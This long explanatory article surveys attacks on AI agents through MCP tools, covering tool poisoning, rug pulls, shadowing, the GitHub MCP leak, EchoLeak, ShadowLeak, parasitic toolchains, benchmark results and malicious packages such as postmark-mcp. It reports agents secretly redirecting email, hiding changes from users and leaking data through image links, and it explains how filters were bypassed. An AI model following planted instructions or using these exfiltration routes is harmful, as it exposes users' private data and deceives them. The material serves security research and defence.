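The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) by Invariant Labs, which makes security software for agents. The company used it for malicious instructions that an attacker hides in a tool description, visible to the model but not to the user. It treated this as a special case of indirect prompt injection and described three forms.

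In the simplest form of the attack, the tool's description is malicious from the start. Invariant Labs built a server with a tool whose stated purpose was to add two numbers, and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. Hidden text in the description led the model to read a settings file and a private key from the user's computer and send both to the server along with the numbers. The settings file often holds the credentials for a user's other MCP servers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full contents, so the user saw only a request to add two numbers.

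A malicious server can also present a harmless tool description, then replace it after the user approves the tool. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull and compared it to software packages that turn malicious in a later version.

The third form, shadowing, uses one server's tool description to change how the model uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server with another fake adding tool, whose description contained a false rule about sending email. Cursor's agent then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient, and its replies didn't mention the change. The attack did not need the model to call the adding tool.

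Shadowing makes the agent another confused deputy. Willison made the same connection that month and warned that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Reviewing each server separately would miss the attack, because the email server is benign and the addition tool has no access to mail.

Later in April, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described another way to delay an attack. The malicious description stays the same, but the model acts on it only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker. Someone who tried the tool for a few minutes before approving it might see nothing wrong.

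### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 7 April, demonstrated an attack that combined a rug pull with shadowing. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a fact of the day. When their server first ran, its tool had a harmless one-line description, which the user approved. The next time it started, the server replaced that description with one containing hidden instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages.

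When the user later sent a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the chat history it had already loaded, so the stolen messages left through WhatsApp itself. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this, because the agent was reading the messages on the user's behalf. Running the malicious server in an isolated environment wouldn't have helped either, since its code did nothing harmful and never contacted the WhatsApp server.

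Cursor asked for confirmation before sending. The dialog identified the recipient only by a phone number, which many people wouldn't recognise as wrong, and the message appeared to be a short greeting. The stolen text was further along the same line, visible only if the user scrolled sideways, and Cursor often hid the scrollbar. A careful user could have caught it, but would have needed to distrust a message they had just asked the agent to send.

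Two days later the company added a version of the attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it while listing recent chats and then leaked information about the user's contacts. This version was harder to get working, and the researchers had to adapt the text to where it would appear. They suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description, perhaps because developers train them to. They also suggested that output is less prominent in the context.

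Both versions show that an attack is possible in a particular setup. Invariant Labs did not report how often its attacks failed.

### How often models followed a poisoned description

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from at least 45 real MCP servers. They had language models draft 1,348 attack cases and checked each one by hand. Each case paired an ordinary request, such as creating a file, with a poisoned tool definition. The researchers added that definition to the server's real ones, gave them all to a model with the request, and recorded the tool calls it requested. They counted an attack as successful if the model requested a call to a real tool that would carry out the harmful act.

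Wang and colleagues tested 20 model settings, counting some models twice because they could run with or without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and a mid-sized Qwen3 model without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%. Attacks that changed one argument in a call the user wanted, like the switched email address in Invariant Labs' test, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. The researchers think these are harder for a model to notice because the call itself matches the request.

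Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text, which may have been partly luck. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these as failures because they were testing whether an attack could work entirely through trusted tools, but such a call might still be useful to a real attacker.

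They also moved attack text from InjecAgent, the 2024 test suite that puts hostile instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions. On the small Qwen3 model they tested, the attack worked 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never worked without it. So a model can score well on InjecAgent and still be very vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions.

Wang and colleagues recorded the tool calls that models generated but did not carry out the attacks. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the tools and then inspected the agent's workspace, for example to check whether sensitive data had changed. They collected 304 working tools from popular MCP servers and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. Combining these with 65 ordinary tasks gave 2,000 attack cases. The cases fall into 12 types, which cover tool names, descriptions, arguments and results,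 and only some of these types are tool poisoning.

The average success rate across ten models was 40.35%. Instructions planted in a description succeeded 20.2% of the time on average, with rates of 66.9% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 48.9% on GPT-5 and 0% on Llama 3.3 70B.

In the most effective single attack, the attack tool gave no instructions and only listed an argument it didn't need, such as the name of the model in use. Models supplied it 76.5% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which had ignored every planted instruction, supplied it in 98.75% of cases, as did GPT-5. The same method could collect information more valuable than a model's name.

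GPT-5's other results fit Invariant Labs' guess about how much weight models give different kinds of text. Tool results that impersonated the user worked in 0.3% of cases and fake error messages in 1.3%, far less often than tool descriptions did. But GPT-5 followed instructions in retrieved documents 30% of the time, so it did not ignore all instructions in tool results.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence, a small model trained to recognise risky tool use. It cut the average attack rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks that agents completed fell from 56.5% to 48.9%. Blocking a suspicious argument, for example, can make a legitimate call fail.

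### Did more capable models resist better?

Both research groups concluded that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, because the attacks exploit a model's skill at using tools and following instructions. The best evidence comes from Qwen3, where Wang and colleagues could turn reasoning on and off in the same model. The attack rate was higher with reasoning at all four sizes they tested, rising from 14.0% to 41.8% in the smallest.

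The evidence on model size is weaker. With reasoning on, the four Qwen3 models had attack rates of 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, from smallest to largest, so the rate did not rise steadily with size. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks (86.4%) and also had the highest attack rate (60.9%). But GPT-5 completed nearly as many tasks (84.3%) with an attack rate of 37.2%. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

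A weak model can look secure, so Zhang and colleagues scored each model by multiplying the share of user tasks it completed by the share of attacks that failed. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, 19.7%, but completed only 34.1% of tasks, so it scored about 0.27 (0.341 × 0.803). GPT-5 scored highest, at about 0.53.

Newer models respond differently to these attacks, though the change is uneven. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the most recent of these tests from 22 to 24 July 2026, with 18 models, 12 framework configurations and 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had a legitimate MCP server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server acted as the attacker's server and recorded everything it received. Of the 9,215 runs with a usable result, 22.9% counted as successful attacks.

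The successes in that figure varied in harm. In about two-thirds of them, the evidence of success was that the agent had made the call the attacker wanted, often to a harmless stand-in. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's web server in 255 runs, or 12.1% of the successes.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
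| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

*A selection of the 18 models tested by Shaikh and Montaruli.*

Anthropic's models improved between generations, with Sonnet's failure rate falling from 14.5% to 1.9%, while Mistral's got worse. The researchers think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in safety training, since neither model size nor release date predicted the results well. Refusals had also become common in at least one model. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, whereas no model in the 2025 test had refused more than 3% of the time. In four of its ten failures, however, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the attacker's call.

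The studies' rates are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 had an attack success rate of 70.9% in Wang's test and 3.6% in this one, so the choice of attacks and the definition of success clearly matter a lot. The 2026 attacks came from published techniques, which may have been in newer models' training data. The researchers also used the same attacks on every model, so an attacker who tailored the text to Claude Fable 5 might succeed more than 0.4% of the time. The test predates the models released in autumn 2026.

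Capability alone did not reliably protect models. Some of the most capable models of 2026 resisted known attacks far better than their predecessors, but others were still easy to attack.

### What the surrounding software contributed

Orchestration frameworks could check tool descriptions before passing them to a model. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the frameworks they tested and found that none did. Nine of the 12 configurations had average attack rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine used OpenAI's interface without a framework, so the other eight added little protection overall. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick, however, varied by 36.5 percentage points between frameworks.

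The remaining three frameworks stood out for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model requested, and the researchers warn against treating it as a secure choice. Smolagents did worst, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which the researchers suspect bypasses safety training based on ordinary tool definitions.

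Huang and colleagues instead compared finished applications, testing four poisoned tools on seven MCP clients in November 2025. Their study was published in March 2026. Each tool attempted a different attack: reading private files, logging the user's tool use, producing a deceptive link or running a script from the internet. The researchers rated each outcome as safe, partial (the attack partly succeeded but met warnings or limits) or unsafe.

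| Client | Model | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, by default | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
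| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor failed all four tests, seven months after Invariant Labs had published attacks on it. Five of the seven clients did not scan tool descriptions, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, scanned them only partially. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every argument before a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. The WhatsApp attack had hidden stolen messages off screen in this way.

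Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Cursor, the clear outlier, used an unspecified mix of models. The three clients that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well, with one partial result each, and the researchers credited many of the blocked attacks to the model's refusal.

Some of the ratings also have little to do with tool poisoning. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal and couldn't produce a clickable link. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when the user explicitly instructed them to, so that test partly measured whether they follow user instructions.

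### "Users choose which servers to install"

Framework makers have generally replied that the danger comes from installing an untrustworthy server, which is the user's decision. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft answered that an attacker "must already control the MCP server", and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. Haystack's maker, deepset, expects users to vet a server as they would any outside service, although it agreed to explain the risk better in its documentation. LangChain held that its library should pass on a server's text unchanged.

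The reply is partly convincing, especially for a server that runs on the user's own computer. Unless it is isolated, such a server is an ordinary program with access to the user's files, so a malicious one can copy a private key directly without tricking a model into doing it. Checking the server's descriptions would do little to protect someone who had already installed it.

This argument is less convincing for a server on the internet, which can't open the user's files or messages by itself. Its description can still influence how the agent uses every other tool, but a user might reasonably assume that a fact-of-the-day service is harmless because it can't access anything important. To choose safely, the user would have to consider each new server in combination with all the others and read text that many clients don't fully display.

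Changes after approval are a bigger problem for the reply, because the user never agreed to the new text. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a user who had read every word of the original description would still have lost their messages. The protocol's change notice doesn't solve this, since a malicious server can leave it unsent. The maintainers of MCP's software libraries made the same point when they rejected one of the five reports. They wrote that the protection is for the application to have tool calls reviewed, "not a notification the attacker controls". But such a review didn't stop the WhatsApp attack, because the dialog hid the details that would have revealed it.

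A client could deal with changed descriptions more directly by storing a hash of a tool's definition when the user approves it, comparing it with each later version and asking again if anything differs. Invariant Labs recommended this practice, called pinning, in its first report. Its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a scanner, released ten days later, that looks for rug pulls as well as poisoned descriptions. More than a year later, none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compared a server's descriptions from one request to the next.

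Pinning would have flagged the fact-of-the-day server on its second launch, though the user would still have had to read the new text and recognise the danger. Pinning can't detect a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, including one that takes effect only after a trigger phrase. It also covers only the tool's definition, so a server could keep its approved description and change the code behind it or the results it returns.

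## May to December 2025: trusted tools that leak data when used together

Pinning a tool's definition, reading its code and refusing suspicious servers all help determine whether a tool is malicious. In May 2025, researchers got an agent to leak private data using only GitHub's official MCP server, whose tools weren't malicious and worked as intended. After that, more of the research examined what an attacker could do with a given set of non-malicious tools.

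The ChatGPT plugin attacks of 2023 had already involved this problem, since WebPilot and Zapier were both legitimate. But OpenAI ran the plugin store and could remove a plugin that was unsafe in combination with others. MCP users combine tools from many makers themselves, and usually nobody reviews the combination.

### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores the files and history of software projects in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

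Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a test on a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. The attacker controlled only the text of one issue on the public repository. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions planted in that issue. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

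The server worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so the agent could open the private repositories even though the task didn't require them. The data left through an ordinary GitHub feature, so a firewall that blocked unfamiliar websites would have let it pass.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs observed that many people choose "Always Allow" instead. Even those who keep the prompts may not read them closely. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic published a 2026 study in which 1,053 developers, paid to take part, each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, though people may take more care on their own machines than in a paid study.

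Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also recommended a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits each session to one repository, and it sells software that enforces such rules. The rule would have blocked this attack, which had to read from one repository and write to another, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

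In August, GitHub (2025) changed its server to scan tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets, and to block any call that contained one. The company warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would not have caught a salary or a plan to emigrate.

In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes hidden text from issues and pull requests but leaves instructions written in plain view. The update also added an optional lockdown mode, which hides from the model any text in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. Lockdown mode would have kept the planted issue away from Claude, but it also hides bug reports from strangers, which are a large part of what public issues are for.

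The lockdown code later turned out to have a flaw. When one copy of the server handled several users, it kept checking permissions with the first user's credentials, so it could misidentify whose text was safe. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) lists this as CVE-2026-48529, with a medium severity score of 6.0.

The December update also let users load individual tools instead of having to load whole groups. GitHub promoted this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, since two of the groups together contain 27 tools. It also has a security benefit, because an agent without any tool that writes to GitHub cannot publish private data there.

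### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can email the employees who do. Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, used this to build an attack it called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack.

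The attacker sent the employee one email, which could come from any address. It sat in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question from the employee. The researchers made retrieval more likely by covering many common office subjects in the email. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. Following the email's instructions, it picked out sensitive information from its context and put it in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the information to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

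Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to use Copilot, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) makes clear. The attack could leak only what was in the model's context at the time, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, according to Reddy and Gujral, so the attack used the chat window to get data out. It had to get past three defenses. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attack email read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

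Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes. One strips this kind of link and image from incoming outside content. The other, which they describe only as reported, lets customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts. By default, though, Copilot could presumably still read a stranger's email alongside internal documents, because summarising the inbox is one of its functions.

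Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both ratings assume that an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. Most of the gap arises because Microsoft judged that the flaw in one component harms something under separate protection, and the US database did not. Scoring systems built for flaws in single programs are awkward to apply when the harm comes from how an assistant connects a mailbox, a file store and a browser.

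Ravia called EchoLeak the first practical attack on an LLM application that adversaries could have used as a weapon. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), a post about Ravia's article, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison's description fits the history better, since Rehberger had stolen email through ChatGPT plugins two years earlier. But Rehberger's victim had to send the chatbot to the attacker's page, whereas EchoLeak needed only an email from the attacker and a routine question from the user.

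ShadowLeak, a similar attack that soon followed, also began with an email, sent to someone who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent leaked data by visiting a web address that contained it. Because the agent browsed from OpenAI's servers, an employer monitoring its own computers might see nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that ShadowLeak's discoverers succeeded in every repeated test under controlled conditions. A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose emails, meeting details and files. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a real microsoft.com address.

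### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison calls this pattern the "lethal trifecta". He applied the term to the GitHub case on the day Invariant Labs published, and explained it fully three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). According to Willison, an attacker can make an agent steal data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. GitHub's server provided all three by itself. In EchoLeak, the private data was the employee's mail and files, the untrusted content was a stranger's email, and the data was sent out through an image.

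Each of these abilities is an intended feature. People connect an assistant to their mail so that it can read private messages, many of which come from strangers.

Willison listed 14 earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He pointed out that these fixes don't help someone who combines tools from several makers, because no single company controls the whole set.

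The route by which data leaves is often the hardest part to recognise, since almost anything that makes a network request can carry data. In September 2025 a researcher showed that Notion's agent could leak a client list through its web search tool. That month, another team found that Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain that Salesforce had approved and then allowed to expire. The team registered the domain and received the data. In January 2026 researchers got round Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses by having the agent upload the user's files to an account they controlled on Anthropic's own file service, which was on the list.

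Willison advises removing one of the three parts, usually the ability to send data out, because an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests and reached personal accounts in June 2026. OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Even an agent that can't send data out can still delete files or change records.

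The trifecta doesn't account for how well a model resists injected instructions, which has become its main weakness as a guide to risk. In 2025 Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily" trick any agent with all three parts. Anthropic has since published a test of Claude Code that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test used auto mode, in which software approves actions in place of the user. In July 2026 none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. A member of the Claude Code team said the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

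Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested that the test might not cover an attack in which an outside software package tells the agent to run a harmful program as a normal part of setup. The test used 72 fixed scenarios, so it is good evidence about those kinds of attacks but weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps adjusting the text. The word "easily" is now wrong for some of the best-defended agents, but the trifecta is still a sound way to find where a successful injection could expose data.

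### Counting the combinations

Suppose an assistant has three tools that bring in outside text, two that read private data and two that send data out. An attacker needs one tool of each kind to steal private data, and there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 such combinations.

The user then adds a web browser, which brings in outside text and can also send data out through the addresses it visits. Four tools now bring in text and three can send data out, so there are 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, twice as many as before. In two of the new combinations, the browser both delivers the attacker's instructions and sends the data out, so the attacker needs only one other tool.

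These are combinations to examine, and none is a proven flaw. An email tool may be able to write only to the user, for example, or the "private" data may be harmless, such as an office lunch menu. The model may also refuse to send the data. The count shows how quickly a review gets longer as users add tools.

The multiplication also shows why Willison recommends removing a whole part. Disconnecting one of the two private sources reduces the 24 combinations to 12, while removing every tool that sends data leaves none. However, that count is correct only if the list includes every way data can leave. A reviewer who counted Copilot's tools for sending data would have missed the image in the chat window.

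### Parasitic toolchains

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for these three kinds of tool in real MCP servers. They call the attack a parasitic toolchain because instructions in outside text take over a legitimate task and make its tools work for the attacker. Unlike in tool poisoning, the attacker in their study cannot install or tamper with a server.

The researchers collected 1,360 servers offering 12,230 tools. A language model labelled the tools from their descriptions, and three people checked the labels. By these labels, 5,666 tools appeared capable of at least one of the three jobs. The researchers then had Cursor use those tools, planting dummy secrets where possible, and reviewed the results. They confirmed that 1,062 tools on 370 servers, or 8.7% of all the tools collected, could do at least one of the jobs. Of these, 487 could bring in outside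 text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with a few tools counted more than once.

"Confirmed" means that a tool can do the job. An email tool that sends email qualifies, so neither the 8.7% nor the 12 combinations above measures flaws. The three groups would give about 37.6 million combinations (487 × 406 × 190), but nobody installs all of those tools. The researchers also couldn't test many of the servers, because about 30% required accounts or credentials that were hard to get, so the true number of capable tools is probably higher.

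To test whether such combinations worked, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular servers. They put instructions on a web page or in an email, asked Cursor to read it, and checked whether private data reached them. Cursor used its default model setting and did not ask for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 total attempts leaked data. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked in eight of its ten attempts. The chain that never worked was meant to copy a work schedule into the name of a music collection. The researchers think a model is less likely to combine such unrelated tools.

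They then tried the web page, file and email chain with several models in up to five applications. They wrote the attack in three styles and ran each version five times.

| Model | Attempts that leaked data |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |

*Totals across applications and attack styles in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.*

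Zhao and colleagues concluded that a model behaves similarly in different applications. Most of the models did, but GPT-4.1 leaked data in nine of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex and only three of 60 elsewhere, so the surrounding software evidently affected its behavior.

The zeros for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are encouraging, but the researchers used the same few texts on every model and did not adapt them to the models that resisted. GPT-5 also did far worse in Zhang's tests of instructions planted in tool descriptions.

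All of these tests ran without human approval, which makes attacks easier but isn't unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that about 20% of new users let an agent run with full automatic approval, and that more than 40% of experienced users do.

The researchers blame MCP for not separating outside text from the choice of tools and for not limiting what a tool may do once a task is under way. Both criticisms are fair, but ChatGPT's plugins had the same weaknesses before MCP existed. The researchers propose, among other remedies, watching for suspicious sequences of calls, such as fetching a web page, reading a local file and then sending an email. Later work developed this idea into defences that track untrusted data from one tool to the next.

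### SCAN-MCP

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, appeared in November 2026. It introduced SCAN-MCP, a program that reads the source code of MCP servers and looks for dangerous tools and dangerous sequences of tools. The study covered 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025.

An ordinary code scanner follows calls between functions, so it cannot find a sequence that exists only because a model uses two tools in turn. SCAN-MCP first locates the code behind each tool, and a language model summarises its inputs and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, such as a file, or create a condition the second needs. Fixed rules discard implausible sequences and any with more than four tools. For each remaining sequence, the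 model drafts a demonstration and predicts its effect, and SCAN-MCP counts the result as a report.

In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool blocks certain dangerous commands, but it checks only the command it receives. An attacker can use the second tool to save a forbidden command in a file, then use the first to run the file. This bypasses the restriction even though each tool follows its own rules.

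In another example, a browser tool visits the attacker's page, a second tool clicks the page's upload button, and a third supplies a private file from the user's computer. The maker of a widely used browser server at first told the researchers that this was outside its security scope. About two weeks later, it fixed the problem by changing how the server handled uploads.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (about 31%) involved more than one tool. To check their quality, the researchers sampled 100 servers, which accounted for 150 of the reports. Analysts tested each report in an isolated virtual machine and confirmed it only if the predicted effect occurred. They confirmed 124 of the 150 (83%), including 19 of the 20 that involved more than one tool.

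They also repeated the 19 confirmed sequences using only the last tool, and the harmful effect did not occur in any of them. This is the study's most direct evidence that the combinations mattered, because it rules out the last tool being dangerous by itself.

The study doesn't support multiplying 27,123 by 83% to estimate about 22,400 flaws. The analysts tested only 150 reports, and the rest are a program's predictions. Several reports can also describe the same underlying mistake. Grouping similar reports reduced the total to 25,511, but the study did not establish how many separate defects remained. For the same reasons, the 31% is only the share of SCAN-MCP's reports that involve several tools, not the share of servers or flaws with this problem.

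The sample also represents the multi-tool reports poorly. The 19 confirmed sequences came from nine servers. All 20 sampled reports came from servers written in Python or TypeScript, and none came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 30.9% of the multi-tool reports in the full set. Longer sequences were also under-represented. The success rate of 19 in 20 may not hold on servers with 50 or more tools.

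The total could be too low as well as too high. When Zha and colleagues switched off the program's filters, the number of reports on the 100 servers rose from 150 to 519. Most of the 519 were wrong, but the analysts confirmed 44 flaws that the program had missed with its filters on. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may also be correct, because the analysts could not always get the accounts or services they needed to test them.

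SCAN-MCP models a broader threat than the lethal trifecta. Its attacker is anyone who can get a server's tools to run, and the harm may be a leak, a deleted file or a hijacked computer. The 8,422 reports are therefore not a count of ways to steal data.

The study examines only combinations of tools within one server. The researchers left out combinations across servers because tools from different makers can share files, web requests, prompts or credentials in ways that are hard to analyse at scale or reproduce. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. A server with 22 tools has 462 ordered pairs, while the whole collection of 90,200 tools would have more than eight billion. Most of those pairs would never be installed together, and a server's source code doesn't show what else its users have installed.

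The GitHub attack used a single server, so SCAN-MCP could in principle examine that combination of tools. It could not do the same for most of the leaks that Zhao and colleagues studied, because they involved more than one server. Only two of their 1,360 servers had confirmed tools for all three jobs, and nine of their ten test chains used tools from three different servers.

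## September 2025 to October 2026: malicious servers, skills and packages

Researchers built the malicious MCP servers of early 2025, such as Invariant Labs' "fact of the day" server, as demonstrations. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a malicious server that was copying real users' email. Over the next 13 months, researchers also found malicious skills, packages and instruction files. Most of these reached users through a registry, a public catalogue from which people install software.

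### From a registry to a user's computer

Suppose the meeting assistant's user wants a new mail tool that runs on their own computer. They find an MCP server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, or on PyPI, its Python counterpart. They add the package's name and an access token for their mail account to the assistant's settings. When the assistant next starts, it downloads the package and runs it with the token and, by default, the user's access to files. If the user connects to a server on the internet instead, they install nothing, and the operator can change the server's code at any time.

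npm and PyPI don't require their staff to approve packages or new versions before publication, and both rely heavily on removing bad packages after someone reports them. If the user's settings don't fix a version number, the assistant may later fetch a newer version without asking. The NSA warns that trusted servers can often change without a new approval. It recommends that organisations audit the servers they use and offer them to staff through an internal registry.

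Most of this applies to ordinary packages too. MCP servers are riskier partly because people give them access to mailboxes and databases, and an agent may call them hundreds of times with nobody watching.

Skills differ more from conventional packages. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task, such as summarising videos. The agent follows the instructions using tools it already has. A harmful skill can therefore consist entirely of plain sentences, whereas a harmful package has to contain or fetch harmful code, which malware scanners look for. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a malicious skill can also act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

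### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, offered an MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published one on npm. Someone else copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp. The publisher appeared to be a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a record of legitimate projects, and the first 15 versions worked as advertised.

Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on a domain that appeared to belong to the same developer. The model received the usual confirmation, with no sign of the extra recipient. Pinning the tool's definition wouldn't have helped, because only the code had changed. Koi's software flagged the new version for its changed behaviour.

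Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% of them represented organisations actively using the package. If each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day, they would have leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, little more than one week at Koi's rate. That total includes the harmless versions, and automated systems often download packages that nobody uses, so neither company's figures confirm any victims.

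Koi reported the package to npm and asked the developer for an explanation. The developer deleted the package without replying. Deleting a package from a registry does not uninstall it, so copies already on users' computers kept working and sending email to the same address.

Other packages have also gone from useful to malicious. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes an add-on for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that began harmless and later stole login tokens, including some that never expired. An honest publisher's package can become malicious too. In November 2025 a self-spreading program infecting npm packages reached the official MCP server of Postman, a maker of software for developers. OSV's vulnerability database entry *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that the infected package stole tokens.

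### When a name leads to the wrong tool

The fake Postmark server benefited from a name that users would expect. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a June 2026 package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database, using the official package's name without the publisher's name. The package sent information about the computer to an outside server as soon as someone installed it, before any agent had called a tool.

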